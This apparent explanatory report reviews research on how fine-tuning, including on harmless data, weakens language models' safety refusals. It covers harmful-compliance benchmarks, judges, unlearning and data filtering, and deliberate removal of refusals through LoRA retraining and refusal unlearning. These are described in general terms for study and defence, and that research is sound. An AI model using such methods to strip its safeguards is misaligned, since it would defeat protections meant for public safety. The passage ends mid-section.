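# Does fine-tuning on harmless or unrelated data unlock knowledge a language model refuses to give?

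## What does it mean for a model to know something and refuse to say it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, it learns grammar, facts and ways of reasoning from an enormous body of text, along with some technical information that could help a person do serious harm. In the second, it learns to act as an assistant, which includes declining certain requests. For example, a commercial chatbot will normally refuse to help with a biological weapon.

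Companies and hobbyists often train a finished model further for their own purposes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that this can weaken those refusals even when the new training data is harmless. Describing this as "unlocking forbidden knowledge" conflates three separate questions: whether the model still refuses, whether its character has changed (it might become rude or malicious), and whether it has the dangerous information at all.

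### Where the knowledge comes from

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are called weights. The first and largest round of training, pretraining, produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

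Language models learn facts gradually. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted chosen facts into the pretraining text of an open model, OLMo-7B, and measured at every step the probability the model assigned to the right words. The probability rose each time the model trained on a fact, then fell until the fact appeared again. Knowledge builds up when the gains exceed the forgetting. "Knowing" is therefore a matter of degree, and a model probably knows textbook biology better than a detail that appeared in two obscure documents. Saying that a model knows something means only that it can produce the information from its weights under some conditions.

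### How a model learns to refuse, and why the knowledge can survive

A base model continues whatever text it receives and has no habit of refusing. Refusals come from safety training, the part of later training in which developers teach a model to turn down harmful requests and behave well. Developers give the model example conversations to imitate, reward answers that people prefer, and penalise answers that people don't. After enough of this training, a model asked for a racist joke will apologise and decline.

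The training procedure grades what the model writes. A model that has lost a piece of information would earn the same reward as one that still has it but apologises instead, so nothing in the training specifically rewards erasing the information. Jain and colleagues (2023) suggested that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of abilities that stay in place.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence for this picture. It compared base models with their finished versions. The researchers gave a model a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and a false one that differed only in the city, and recorded its internal state at every point as it processed each. Then they ran the false statement again, replacing one piece of the internal state with the matching piece from the true run. If the model's verdict shifted from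 false towards true, that piece evidently carried the relevant fact. Repeating this for every piece gave a map of where the model keeps such facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the maps before and after the full course of later training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, so training had left the facts about where they were. But the internal signal that goes with refusing differed clearly between the base model and the finished one.

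Du and colleagues used harmless facts about cities, numbers and translations. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that models often refuse to answer, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. They got past the refusals of three small open models and recorded the numbers the models gave. Separately, they gave each model a bland sentence that only mentioned the occupation, and fitted a linear formula (a "probe") to predict the withheld number from the model's internal state. For the largest model, predictions and answers correlated at around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some. Probes fitted on the base model often worked on the finished model too, though they did worse for political figures and invented names.

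That is good evidence that refusal training can leave a withheld answer in place, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, and Shrivastava and Holtzman didn't check whether the models' answers were true. The evidence also comes from three small models and a set of social-science questions, so it doesn't settle whether a large model retains laboratory protocols it refuses to give. Still, the two results are consistent, and neither gives any reason to expect safety training to delete what a model learned in pretraining.

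### Who fine-tunes models, and on what

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input *u* with a wanted answer *a*, and the training looks for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes the wanted answers more probable. In symbols, it minimises

Σ −log p(*a* | *u*; θ + Δθ)

over all the examples. The formula has no term for keeping refusals intact. If they survive, it's because the change happened to leave them alone, or because whoever ran the training took separate steps to protect them.

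Some business customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples to a company's service, which trains a private version without giving them the weights. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such a service or had announced one, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers. It will take no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027, though their tuned models will run until the company retires the base models. Microsoft had extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for current customers in February 2026. Hundreds of customers had used tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as davevoutila wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) on the company's blog. Google and Amazon still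 sold managed fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement, according to the software firm Tessl.

The other route is to download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which anyone with suitable hardware can do. Once developers publish the weights, they can't recall them or see what people do with them. A company that sells fine-tuning can at least inspect the data and test the result, but nobody can check the fine-tuning of a downloaded model this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

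It helps to distinguish four kinds of fine-tuning data. The first and most common is ordinary tasks, such as summaries, customer service, and general collections of instructions and answers. The second has harmless content in an offensive style, such as a correct explanation of how to remove a wine stain, with a lot of swearing. The third is mild requests that the model used to refuse, where an answer would do little damage. What counts as mild depends partly on company policy. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that most models they tested would give legal advice, while one of Google's refused every such request. The fourth is dangerous material.

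A model that produces dangerous material after being fine-tuned on it may just be reproducing its training data. Ordinary tasks, offensive style and mild requests contain none of the dangerous information. If a model starts giving out that information after training on them, the information must have come from somewhere else, and the change in behavior must have spread from the inputs in the training data to inputs of a quite different kind. This spread is called transfer. Benign fine-tuning is a narrower term for training on data with no harmful requests or answers in it. It clearly covers ordinary tasks, but a set of formerly refused requests, however mild, is a borderline case.

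### Refused, suppressed, or never learned

Where could the information have come from? That depends on the state it was in before the fine-tuning.

Refused knowledge is information that a model holds in its weights but declines to give. Models that are trained on a broad range of internet text and then safety-trained normally have some.

Developers can also try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model while leaving the rest intact, using further training called unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch on the same data minus the unwanted part. Current methods often fall short of this, and apparently forgotten material can return after later training, so "suppressed" is a safer description than "removed". When questioned about suppressed knowledge, a model tends to give an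 uninformative or irrelevant answer, where a refusing model would apologise.

A model may also never have learned the material because its developer removed it from the pretraining text, a method called data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored low on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, but did as well as the unfiltered model on general abilities.

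The borders between these states are blurry. Filters miss some material, and a capable enough model might work out part of a missing topic from the ordinary science around it. *DETER* (2026) describes an intermediate method that holds back the learning of a subject during pretraining. The distinction still matters a lot, because people easily confuse two meanings of "absent from the training data".

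If a model learned dangerous information in pretraining, fine-tuning on harmless data only has to weaken the model's refusal for that information to come out. This is entirely possible, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

If the information was also absent from pretraining, a model whose refusal has been weakened still can't provide it, and fine-tuning on customer-service dialogues won't help because they don't contain the missing facts. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues showed substantial resistance even to fine-tuning on as many as 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, so fine-tuning on other subjects seems very unlikely to teach them that material. The filtered models could still use such information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, but they were then reading it rather than recalling it.

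### How researchers measure refusal

In a refusal test, researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a judge, now usually another language model, decides whether each reply is a refusal. The share of requests that the model answers is its harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate even when no attack is involved. To measure how much fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, researchers run the same list before and after and take the difference between the two rates.

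Three lists come up again and again. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and later work calls this list HEx-PHI. GPT-4 scores every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the headline figure is the share of replies that get a 5. SORRY-Bench, the list by Xie and colleagues, has 440 requests spread evenly over 44 topics. Its judge counts a reply as compliance if it gives substantial help, even when the help follows an apology, and as refusal if it opens with "Sure" and then offers nothing. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 requests in six categories and a graded score:

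score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and the judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that complies but contains no useful information.

Measured harmfulness depends heavily on the judge. When Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human raters, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own judge was off by 0.01 on average. Results also depend on the list of requests. GPT-4o complied with 30% of SORRY-Bench in 2024, but that list includes requests for legal advice as well as help with serious crimes, so the figure doesn't measure how much dangerous information GPT-4o gives away. Rates from different lists shouldn't be compared, but a change in one model's rate on the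 same list is informative.

Even a perfect compliance rate would leave out whether the answers are any good. The share of requests that end in a usable dangerous answer is a product:

usable dangerous answers = compliance rate × accuracy when complying

The figures below are invented, purely to show how the two factors interact.

| Invented case | Compliance rate | Accuracy when complying | Usable dangerous answers |
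|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals intact, knowledge present | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Refusals gone, knowledge present | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Refusals gone, knowledge mostly absent | 80% | 5% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the model with intact refusals gives 12 usable answers. With its refusals removed, it gives 480, forty times as many, although it has learned nothing new. The model that mostly lacks the knowledge also has no refusals, but it gives only 40. The two models without refusals have the same compliance rate, so a study that reported only that rate would not show the difference between them.

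The accuracy figure has to come from the model's answers to the dangerous requests. A score on ordinary biology questions can't replace it, because the model may be weaker on the dangerous material, and whatever removed the refusals may also have damaged its abilities. Souly and colleagues found such damage with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Their graded score partly captures quality, but it rates how convincing an answer is, and a fluent answer can be convincing even when one essential step is wrong.

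## Does ordinary, harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals?

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a model's refusals. Some models comply with fewer harmful requests afterwards.

The evidence goes back to 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used public data. They trained both models on Alpaca, from Stanford University, and Dolly, from the software company Databricks, which are general collections of instructions and answers. They also trained Llama-2, with an image encoder attached, on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about pictures. Each run made one pass through its data. The researchers used the official recommended settings for Llama-2, and OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of passes, so these runs were close to what a careful customer would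 have done.

They then gave each model their 330 prohibited requests before and after training. The figures below show the share of replies that got the worst possible harmfulness score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
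| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 18 of these replies to about 105, and Llama-2 went from 1 to about 53. The "before" figures differ a little between datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt (standing instructions to the model). For each dataset, the researchers used the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the rise.

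Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other kinds, in both models and with every dataset. The original safety training may have covered some subjects more thoroughly than others. With such uneven effects, average harmfulness across 11 kinds of misuse could rise a lot while the refusals that matter most for public safety weaken much less. Mixing up to 1,000 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of reply to about a fifth of the requests.

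### Later tests on small open models

Results like these don't show how much of each difference is due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They took versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions, cut to 14,624 examples each, and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, five times on each set. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data and tested each copy on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench.

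In every case the fine-tuned models complied substantially more often than the originals, but the size of the increase varied between runs. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests due to chance alone. A researcher who compared two remedies using one run of each could easily pick the wrong one. It is also unclear which versions of the models were fine-tuned, because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions without that training. If the experiments used those versions, the models refused less to begin with, so fine-tuning had fewer refusals to remove.

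The same study tested whether any fine-tuning weakens refusals or whether the effect depends on the data. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. Harmful compliance was far lower than after training on the original answers, and one pass through the self-written Dolly answers brought it below the starting level. So fine-tuning alone isn't enough to weaken refusals. The training answers also seem to need to differ, in content or format, from what the model would have written.

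If fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers weakens refusals, the language of the answers might matter too. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with a language model's help, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Irish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models from three families, with three random seeds per language. Native speakers corrected translations of SORRY-Bench so that the researchers could test each model in English and in the language of its training data.

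The three model families responded differently. Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests at the start. One pass through the training data raised this to 65.5% with the English set, 72.0% with the Portuguese and 76.8% with the Hindi. Llama-3.2-1B started at 34.5% and ended between 38.4% and 50.5% after training on the same three sets. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B started at 83.2% and fell to 69.8% after the English data and 36.5% after the Hindi. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged it, so the fall probably doesn't mean it had become safer.

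Safety tests in one language can miss weakened refusals in another. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally lowered that rate. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A company that fine-tuned it for Brazilian customers but tested its safety only in English would have missed this increase.

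A test of general ability would not have revealed the change either. Gemma-3-1B complied more as its score on a short general-knowledge exam went up, while Llama-3.2-1B complied more as its score went down. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a small check on larger models, with gentler training. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied more and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less, the same directions as the smaller models in each family.

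The effect also appears in models that take speech as input. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers, then played them harmful requests in a synthetic voice. Their headline compliance rate of 87% comes from training data they specially selected, so it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study of training data, likewise cites earlier work which found that the loss of safety is concentrated in a subset of the harmless examples.

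Roh and colleagues used random samples for comparison, and these represent ordinary fine-tuning. On one list of requests, Audio Flamingo 3 went from 7.7% to between 13.9% and 24.6%, depending on how much of the data it trained on. Qwen2.5-Omni went from 0.2% to between 5.2% and 12.3%. Kimi-Audio started at 4.6% and was at 5.4% after training on a quarter of the data, 2.9% after half and 32.7% after three quarters. Including a second list of requests, 15 of the 18 comparisons show a rise. That is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but Kimi-Audio's figures vary too much for any one of them to mean much.

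### Studies that found little lasting loss

People usually fine-tune a model until it gets better at a task, but most safety experiments stop training at an arbitrary point. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, therefore tracked task performance alongside safety. They trained four models on five datasets, with four combinations of settings each, for five passes through the data. One dataset was Alpaca. The other four have answers that a program can mark as right or wrong: school maths problems (GSM8k), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ).

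After each pass, they asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions from four published lists, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for classifying harmful content, judged the replies. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes and then fell. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average than at the start. Both 8-billion-parameter models were roughly back where they began, and Qwen3-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful replies, had improved. Accuracy on the tasks was generally highest after the last pass, so a customer would most likely use that version.

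The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful, for the version of each model that scored best on its task.

| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
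| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The 8-billion-parameter models' results changed by less than three points in either direction, except for the two large numbers in the multiple-choice column, which are probably measurement errors. Nobody has explained the recovery in later passes.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on seven datasets with definite right answers, including maths, sentence completion and multiple choice. They concluded that ordinary users who train on such data in the usual way are unlikely to end up with a harmful model by accident. But *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests after training on maths, on sentiment classification and on code. Both studies used the GSM8k maths problems, so the type of task alone can't explain why their results differ.

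In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca and on small engineering, legal and cybersecurity sets, and it also held up fairly well. Average compliance rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%. These figures come from requests disguised by automated jailbreaks, so they measure how well the model resists an attacker and can't be compared with rates for plain requests. The test also seems to have been small. Every percentage for a single jailbreak is a multiple of 1.25, allowing for rounding, as it would be if there were 80 requests. In that case, the largest rise for any one jailbreak was four requests, which is hard to distinguish from no rise at all.

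### Why the results disagree

The effect of fine-tuning depends partly on how well the original safety training taught the model to refuse. Llama-2-7b-Chat refused nearly everything on Qi and colleagues' list, so its compliance rate could essentially only rise. Qwen3-0.6B complied with most of SORRY-Bench before fine-tuning, so its rate had a lot of room to fall.

Larger models seem to keep their refusals better after harmless fine-tuning. Gemma-3-4B's refusals changed less than Gemma-3-1B's in English, and Llama-3.1-8B ended nearer its starting point than Llama-3.2-1B did. But these comparisons involve only a few pairs of models, and the models in each pair may differ in safety training as well as size. GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably larger than any of them, and its refusals weakened more than Llama-2-7b-Chat's.

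The kind of data also matters. Eiras and colleagues suggest that Alpaca and Dolly make a model more obedient and less cautious because they train it to do whatever the user asks, and that maths problems do this much less. This is plausible but can't be quite right, because harmful compliance stayed close to zero after training on ORCA, another general collection of instructions, whose answers include detailed explanations. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ORCA and found a harmful compliance rate of 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. The rates for Dolly and Alpaca in the same study were 16.0% and 18.5%. ORCA resembled a set of safety examples slightly more than the other two did, but Kim and colleagues doubted that such a faint resemblance could explain the result by itself.

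Training on data with explicit reasoning steps may offer some protection. When Roh and colleagues trained two of their audio models on such data, compliance rose less on one list of requests and fell on the other. The models sometimes began to comply, worked through the request, and then declined. The explanations in ORCA may have had a similar effect, but none of these studies tested that.

#### How hard the training pushes

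Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many steps. The person running it chooses how large each step is and how many examples to average over for each one. Large steps based on few examples make training unstable. Qi and colleagues noticed that such settings weaken refusals more, and Kim and colleagues later argued that this instability explains most of the weakening.

For Llama-2-7b-Chat fine-tuned on the Dolly data, the best of many combinations of settings cut the harmful compliance rate from 16.0% to 4.6%, while the model's score for following ordinary instructions rose slightly. With Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, and the instruction-following score dropped slightly. Two other small models had much higher harmful compliance rates after standard fine-tuning on Dolly. Better settings cut the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3.

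These are large improvements, with some caveats. Most of the headline rates come from searching for refusal phrases, a crude method that Souly and colleagues found to overstate harmfulness, though a language-model judge also showed improvement. The better settings also made all three models answer fewer complicated but harmless requests. For Llama-2 the share fell from 80% to 75%, so part of the apparent gain in safety may be a general reluctance to answer. On a harder list of jailbreak requests, Llama-2's rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Finding good settings also took a lot of trial and error, and a customer who never tests refusals has no reason to look for them and can't tell when they have been found.

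Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat, without using any training data. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while the model's general usefulness declined only slowly. This helps explain why fine-tuning settings matter so much. Refusing seems to be easier to disrupt than most of what the model does, so almost any large enough change in the weights can weaken it. They then kept a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, which holds the model closer to where it started. This lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Dolly to 2.7%.

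The results of Hawkins and colleagues partly fit this account. With gentler settings, training on 1,000 harmless English examples took Gemma-3-1B from 30.2% to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% under their main settings. The gentler settings reduced the loss to about 14 points but did not eliminate it.

The number of passes over the training data also matters, but studies disagree about whether more passes increase or reduce harmfulness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness fall in later passes, while Fraser and colleagues found that it stayed high or kept rising. Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance often dropped to zero after five passes, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. A falling rate of harmful answers can therefore mean either that refusals have returned or that the model no longer works properly.

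#### Which list, and which judge

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test prompts rather than from the models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths and compared its final harmfulness with the original model's. The tuned model was clearly safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 unambiguously harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

Judges also disagree, partly because they measure different things. The SORRY-Bench judge measures compliance, while Llama Guard checks for harmful content and can pass a reply that engages with a bad request but says nothing dangerous. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both to models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes through the training data, harmfulness fell and compliance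 rose.

The choice of judge may account for part of the conflict over later passes. The same researchers at Canada's National Research Council produced both studies, and both trained a Llama-3.2-1B model on Alpaca. The 2025 study used the SORRY-Bench judge and found no recovery, while the 2026 study relied mainly on Llama Guard and found one. The settings also differed, so the judge can't account for the whole difference, but for this model it would be enough to reverse the trend.

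Neither judge measures how bad a reply is. Fraser and colleagues scored replies to the hate-speech requests for toxicity, meaning how likely a reader is to find them offensive. After training on Dolly, Mistral-7B's replies became more toxic on average, and the most toxic ones became much more so. Llama-3.2-1B complied more often too, but the average toxicity of its replies changed less. When asked for insults to use on a relative, it produced a feeble remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance.

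### When a one-letter answer counts as dangerous

The two strange numbers in the multiple-choice column are examples of a measurement going badly wrong. A typical ARC question asks which of four forms of energy turns into sound when a baby shakes a rattle. The right answer is mechanical energy, but the answer in the training example is only the letter C. After Qwen3-4B trained on about 2,200 of these examples, its accuracy on new questions rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, so the fine-tuning worked from the customer's point of view.

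It also taught the model that the proper reply to anything is a single letter. Suppose that someone now asks it how to commit a serious crime, and it replies "C". This isn't a refusal, since the model hasn't declined anything, but it gives no help either. How it counts depends entirely on the judge:

- A search for refusal phrases finds no apology, so it counts the reply as compliance.
- StrongREJECT's formula gives (1 − 0) × (0 + 0) / 2 = 0, because the reply is neither specific nor convincing.
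- Llama Guard has to classify a harmful request followed by a stray letter, which is probably unlike anything in its own training. It marked many of these replies unsafe.

In one case, somebody asked for help destroying evidence of a murder. The original Llama-3.1-8B opened with a refusal and then gave tips anyway. The version trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE". Llama Guard marked both replies unsafe.

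Across all 1,840 questions, multiple-choice training raised the number of Qwen3-4B replies that Llama Guard judged harmful from about 497 to about 897. True-or-false training, which produces answers nearly as short, lowered it from about 497 to about 95. Both changes probably reflect, in part, how Llama Guard happens to classify replies that make no sense, since it's very hard to believe that one quiz format made the model almost twice as dangerous and the other made it five times safer.

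Vishnubhotla and colleagues caught the problem by reading the replies and measuring their perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. Garbled or irrelevant text tends to score high. Among the saved versions of Qwen3-4B, those whose replies had higher perplexity also got higher harmfulness ratings. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores as an easy precaution.

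This kind of error casts doubt on results from models trained to give very short answers. It doesn't account for the original finding, because models trained on Alpaca still answer in sentences, so nonsense is much less likely to be mistaken for a harmful answer.

It can also make a remedy look better than it is. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. A variant called SafeLoRA compares a base model with its safety-trained version to estimate the direction in which safety training moved the weights, then corrects the parts of the add-on that stray too far from it. On the multiple-choice data, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen3-4B had a harmfulness rate of 5.8%, compared with 48.7% for ordinary LoRA, and lost only one point of accuracy. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that SafeLoRA also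 kept replies more coherent on tasks with short answers, so much of the improvement may just come from the model answering in full sentences again.

Where the replies make sense, SafeLoRA clearly helps in some cases but isn't reliable. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school maths, it cut harmfulness from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. For the same model trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version lost four points of accuracy and was more harmful than ordinary LoRA (6.7% against 3.6%). With SafeLoRA, Qwen3-8B did worse on both measures when trained on the science data, while Qwen3-4B did better on both when trained on the maths.

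### How large is the effect, and has anyone tested current models?

Fine-tuning small Llama models on general instruction data such as Alpaca or Dolly, with standard training settings, nearly always raises their rate of harmful compliance, typically by between a few points and 20. In other settings, even the direction of the change is hard to predict. Gemma-3-1B's rate more than doubled in English, several Qwen models' rates fell, and the rates of 8-billion-parameter models trained on maths or science hardly changed. A difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence unless the researchers repeated the training, since Fraser and colleagues got a nine-point gap from chance.

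A fine-tuned model needs its own safety test in the languages its users speak, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. The original model's test results are a poor guide to how safe the fine-tuned model is.

None of these studies fine-tuned a current frontier model. The largest open model among them has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, and the newest closed model is the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, for \$17 and \$38 per run, and its harmful compliance rate fell. That is encouraging for customers, but it is little evidence about the model itself, because OpenAI's log recorded a check against its usage policies before the tuned model became available, and the company may have added other protections that outsiders can't see. The tuned models answered few hate-speech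 requests, but some of their replies were more toxic than anything the original had produced.

Frontier models may hold up better, but the evidence for this is weak. Size seems to help, reasoning before answering may help, and a company that runs the fine-tuning can add its own safeguards. But the evidence comes from models a small fraction of the size, with different safety training, and the studies of small models don't agree well enough to support much extrapolation. Testing frontier models would require access to their weights or to a fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has closed its self-serve service to new customers.

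## Does training a model to answer one kind of refused request open the others?

Training a model on summaries or general instructions can remove refusals as a side effect. Developers and researchers also remove them on purpose, by training a model to answer requests it used to refuse. In most of these experiments, refusals on other subjects also weaken, but unevenly, and some remain.

Some early evidence comes from Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), who tried to remove nearly all of a model's refusals at once. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests. On a test of 783 requests in seven categories, including hate, hacking and misinformation, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the retrained one refused 5 (0.6%).

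That alone doesn't show transfer, because the training had covered all seven categories. But after training, Lermen and colleagues added an eighth category, copyright, with 103 requests such as one for the full text of a newspaper article. With these included, the model refused 1.9% of requests, or about 17 out of 886. So it refused about 12 of the copyright requests and answered about 91, although its training had contained nothing about copyright.

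This evidence is suggestive but weak. Lermen and colleagues give the original model's refusal rate only for the seven categories other than copyright, and they describe many of the copyright requests as relatively benign, so the original model may have answered plenty of them. The retrained model also refused about 12% of copyright requests, compared with 0.6% of requests in the categories it had trained on, so any spread was incomplete. A better test would remove refusals in one category and measure refusals in all the others before and after.

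### Removing one category of refusals at a time

Some users have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less on a single subject. People who defend computer systems need to discuss attacks, and many have run into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders that is more permissive about cybersecurity. A hospital might similarly want a model that gives medical advice, but neither the hospital nor the defenders need one that will also help with a bomb.

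Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether developers can remove a model's refusals in one category without affecting the others. They used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tried to remove each model's refusals on either cybersecurity or "safety". Here "safety" means only physical safety, which covers requests about weapons and questions from people who might hurt themselves.

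They compared two methods. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the model example answers to the requests. The other, which they call refusal unlearning, only discouraged the model's existing refusals and gave it no harmful answers to imitate. (Despite the name, it isn't meant to remove any knowledge.) They measured refusals in seven categories. The table shows the results of refusal unlearning in four of them, as a percentage of test requests.

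| Model | Refusals removed | Physical safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 94 | 67 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Cybersecurity | 64 | 6 | 94.5 | 99 |
| Mistral-7B | Physical safety | 36.6 | 10 | 39.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 98 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cybersecurity | 91 | 10 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Physical safety | 18.3 | 13 | 62 | 71 |

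Training on cybersecurity removed nearly all of both models' cybersecurity refusals and barely changed their scores for bias and toxicity, which is mostly what a security company would want. The main side effect was on physical safety, where refusals fell by 30 points for Mistral and 7 for Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced physical-safety refusals, by 19 points for Mistral and 15 for Qwen.

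Training on physical safety did much more damage to other categories. Mistral's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 67% to 10%, and its bias score fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. Refusals also fell in categories where they were already less common, from 46% to 17% for medical and legal requests and from 28% to 9.5% for privacy requests.

Fine-tuning sometimes removed a larger share of refusals in an untrained category than in the trained one. Training Mistral to drop its physical-safety refusals removed about 61% of them, along with about 85% of its cybersecurity refusals. For Qwen, the losses were 81% and 86%.

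#### What the asymmetry shows

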